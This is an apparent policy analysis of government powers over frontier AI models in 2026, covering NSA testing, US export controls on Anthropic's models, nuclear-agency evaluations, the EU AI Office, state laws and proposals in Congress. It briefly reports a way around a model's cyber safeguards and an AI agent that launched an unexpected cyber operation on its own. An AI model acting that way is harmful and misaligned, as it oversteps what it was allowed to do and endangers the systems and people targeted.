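President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government. The director of the NSA, which spies on foreign communications and protects classified American networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

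A developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which the two choose together. The public launch may come later. Because 30 days is the maximum, a company could offer two days and still follow the framework. Earlier drafts set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

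The order gives the testing to an agency with expertise and influence, but it covers only cyber risks. A model with expert knowledge of pathogens but poor hacking skills would not qualify for testing. The order does not mention CAISI, and it gives CAISI's parent institute, NIST, only an advisory role. The NSA seems keen to do the testing. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

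The order also states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, explains that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a statute authorising it, and that courts would have blocked any attempt. But NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order provides the basis for a compulsory system, because the government will have a benchmark for when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The benchmark is an advance on the CAC's filing, at least for hacking. However, outsiders cannot check a classified threshold, and developers see their results only if officials choose to share them.

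The White House had still not published the framework by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders did not know exactly which models it covered, or whether a developer that joined could still share a model with a foreign government. If developers could not, AISI might lose early access to American models even if it had good relations with the companies.

### The export controls on Fable 5

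On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before foreign nationals could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic then disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans. It presumably could not sort its users by nationality quickly enough.

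Anthropic said the government was worried about a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. The company called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written evidence.

The letter rested on two legal grounds, according to Cyber Security News. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that a foreign military-intelligence service will use it. The department had never used the 2018 provision against a commercially available AI model.

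Neither ground fits a chatbot well. Export law mainly controls transfers of goods, software and technology. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if that person receives the technology. A Fable 5 user receives answers and never sees the weights. The department could have argued that some answers contained controlled technology, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the letter targeted the models and identified no such answers. The essay adds that the department could, in principle, have put the models on its list of controlled items. The Biden administration created a category for the weights of advanced closed models in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply.

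Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export-control law. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on June 30, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The withdrawal probably saved the department from having to defend the order in court. A challenge would have been difficult anyway, because the 2018 act exempts most such decisions from the judicial review that usually applies to government agencies. Anthropic would have had to argue that the department had exceeded its authority under the act or violated the Constitution.

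The episode showed that the US government can take a leading model off the market within a day. But export control has large gaps as a way to manage catastrophic risk. It does not stop an American from misusing a model, or a developer's American staff from using one internally. It also generally does not apply to technology that anyone can freely download, so it is of little use for controlling open-weight models.

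The government did not publish a threshold either. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" of licensing. It suggests that officials were less worried about the model than eager to punish Anthropic, which had been fighting the administration over military uses of Claude. That motive is hard to prove, but the government cannot easily refute it because it has published neither its test nor its evidence.

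OpenAI was more accommodating two weeks later. On June 26, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). On July 8, the administration cleared the model for general release.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events, together with the secret framework, amount to a licence that is voluntary only in name. The think tank often criticises the administration, and Conner wrote both this analysis and the one on the framework's open questions, so the two are not independent. But his description of events is persuasive, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and delayed a launch without receiving a legal order.

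This looks a lot like the CAC's large-model filing, which uses unpublished tests and gives officials wide discretion. The American version is less settled. It rests on two cases in one month, and a company with a strong legal team and less to lose might refuse the next request. Conner wants Congress to replace it with a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

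### The nuclear security agency

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear warheads, has run classified evaluations of AI models since 2024, starting with Anthropic's Claude. Its specialists know secrets that most company testers can't legally see, so they can tell whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the agency had built a filter that distinguished worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96 percent accuracy in early tests.

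Anthropic provided its models voluntarily, but an unusually strong law covers the agency's field. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never seen a government file. The government can ask a court to block disclosure and can prosecute people who spread the information. In 1979 it won an injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

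The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 might support a court order against a model that produced nuclear weapon designs, although it is hard to predict how judges would apply a law that old to software that writes text on request. Officials worried about biological weapons have no comparable law to use. American law on dangerous pathogens mostly controls who may hold the organisms and does not make knowledge about them secret.

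### The EU AI Office

The European Union is the main exception to the claim that Western bodies lack power over frontier models. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office could only engage informally with companies until August 2, 2026, but has been able to compel them since then.

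The act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this group if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. The developer must test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents.

If the office suspects a problem, it can first demand information and documents. If these do not settle the matter, or if its panel of independent scientists warns of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do it. The company must then provide access, which can include the source code. Finally, the office can ask the company to fix, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This is formally a request, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores it or refuses to provide information. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* explains that the rules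 also apply to American companies that offer models in Europe.

For a developer with €30 billion in annual turnover, the largest possible fine would be €900 million, or about 11 days of revenue. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be less than 20 minutes of revenue for a company with $30 billion a year. A company could be fined for several violations, but it would need hundreds to owe as much as €900 million.

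The office cannot make a company wait for approval before launch, and the act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. So the office can usually act only after people have started using a model, which is too late to recall open weights. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

The European Commission seems in no hurry to use its strongest powers. Its answers to common questions call "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool and say that in one important way "nothing changes in August", though it may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model as a measure for serious cases. It is unclear whether the office has made any formal demand since August. A request for documents, unlike a recall of a leading model,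 could easily stay confidential.

According to Soares (2026), the first report of an AI agent launching an unexpected cyber operation by itself emerged days before the office's powers took effect. The incident was an obvious subject for the office's first questions. According to Lawfare, the office's choices in its first months will determine whether companies take its code of practice seriously. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, which describes how they can comply with the act.

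The AI Office also has fewer testers than one would expect given its powers. In 2025 the Commission listed more than 125 staff for the whole office, including lawyers, policy officials and people who promote the use of AI, while AISI has more than 100 technical staff. The Commission also sought contractors that year, for about €9 million, to help evaluate risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. So even a body with strong legal powers may have to buy much of the expertise it needs to use them, as the CAC would.

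European enforcement can also be slow. Under another digital law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and issued its first €120 million fine two years later. Frontier models usually become obsolete in much less time. The office could move faster in an emergency, but a company can challenge its decisions in court.

American opposition could make enforcement even harder. CAISI is tasked with guarding American technology against burdensome foreign rules, which could set the US government's best testers against the EU's AI Office, the Western regulator with the most power. An American export control could also forbid a developer from giving the AI Office the access that European law requires.

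### California and New York

The two American state laws create much less enforcement capacity. SB 53's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish a safety policy and follow it. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which also deals with earthquakes and wildfires. This arrangement resembles the emergency planning Zhang and colleagues propose for China.

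The Californian law also requires developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally, a stage that China's filing does not cover. It bars companies from retaliating against employees who report serious dangers. But the state has no right to test a model or stop its release, and the emergency office lacks the staff to repeat a company's evaluations.

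SB 53 lets the attorney general punish a company for breaking its promises, but an early dispute shows that this could be hard to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own policy required. OpenAI denied this, and the two disagreed largely about how to read an ambiguous passage in the policy. Companies can therefore reduce their legal risk by keeping their promises vague.

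New York is creating something closer to a regulator. Under the RAISE Act, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers and publish annual reports. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience questioning and fining powerful companies, but it will still have to find people who understand dangerous-capability tests. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, much less than California usually allows.

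Both laws face opposition from Washington. In December 2025, Trump ordered officials to identify state AI laws to challenge and tied the review to federal grants. The Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 solely to fight such laws in court, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the administration needs a court victory or an act of Congress. Meanwhile, the threat of a lawsuit may make state officials more cautious about bringing a first case.

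### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have written several bills that would create federal powers. In June 2026 a bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, proposed twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. It would also put existing federal programmes into law and block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours. The FRONTIER Act followed in July. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, thought it could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI.

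In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would have let Washington block unsafe AI models, a power CAISI's testers lack. It would also have given AI companies a legal duty of care, meaning an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would have overridden state AI laws as well.

The draft soon ran into trouble. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had little consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. Two weeks later the bipartisan talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (2026) reports that a Republican objection then blocked a separate AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner,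 a Democrat, although two of his other bills passed.

The Democrats' victory in the November midterms improves the chances of a law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the victory could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but does not expect it to end the patchwork of state rules. Trump can still veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

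The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. On September 29 Trump and leading AI companies agreed on an accord that includes independent audits, and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In December the six signatories, SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, accepted deadlines. By December 31 each will hire an outside auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

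The deadlines make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but the accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). It also has no penalties of its own. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might be able to punish one that falsely claimed in public to have met a commitment. It could not use that power to stop a company from openly abandoning the accord.

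### Britain's unwritten bill

In July 2024 the British government promised a law covering the developers of the most powerful AI models. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the law would make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give AISI more independence. More than two years after the promise, AISI still has no statutory powers.

The obstacle is mostly a lack of political will, since a British government with a large majority can pass almost any law. Ministers have courted American technology investment, and a bill that offended Washington or the developers could put some of it at risk. Britain is also a much smaller market than the European Union, so a company might launch a model late in Britain, or not at all, if Parliament made testing a condition of sale.

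Even a British law that gave AISI a right to test models might not solve the problem that Anthropic's refusal exposed in September. If the US government barred a developer from showing an unreleased model to foreigners, the developer would have to break either US or British law. The two governments would need an agreement that gave AISI's testers access.

### How long legislation takes

Adding legal authority can take years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later. California was much faster with SB 53, which went from introduction to signature in about nine months and took effect three months later. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the governor signed it that December, and developers have until January 2027 to comply.

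The state laws moved quickly partly because their supporters stopped seeking the power to block a model. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's bill contained a similar ban when it passed, but the final version dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines from $30 million to $3 million. Legislators agreed much more readily to make companies disclose their risks than to let an official stop a launch.

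A disaster could change this within weeks, as financial crises and terrorist attacks have done in other fields. But a law Congress wrote in a hurry would still need an agency, staff and rules before anyone could enforce it. Both the House draft and the Senate negotiators' draft would override state laws. If such a law removed the Californian and New York rules before a federal regulator was ready, American developers would temporarily have fewer enforceable duties than they have now.
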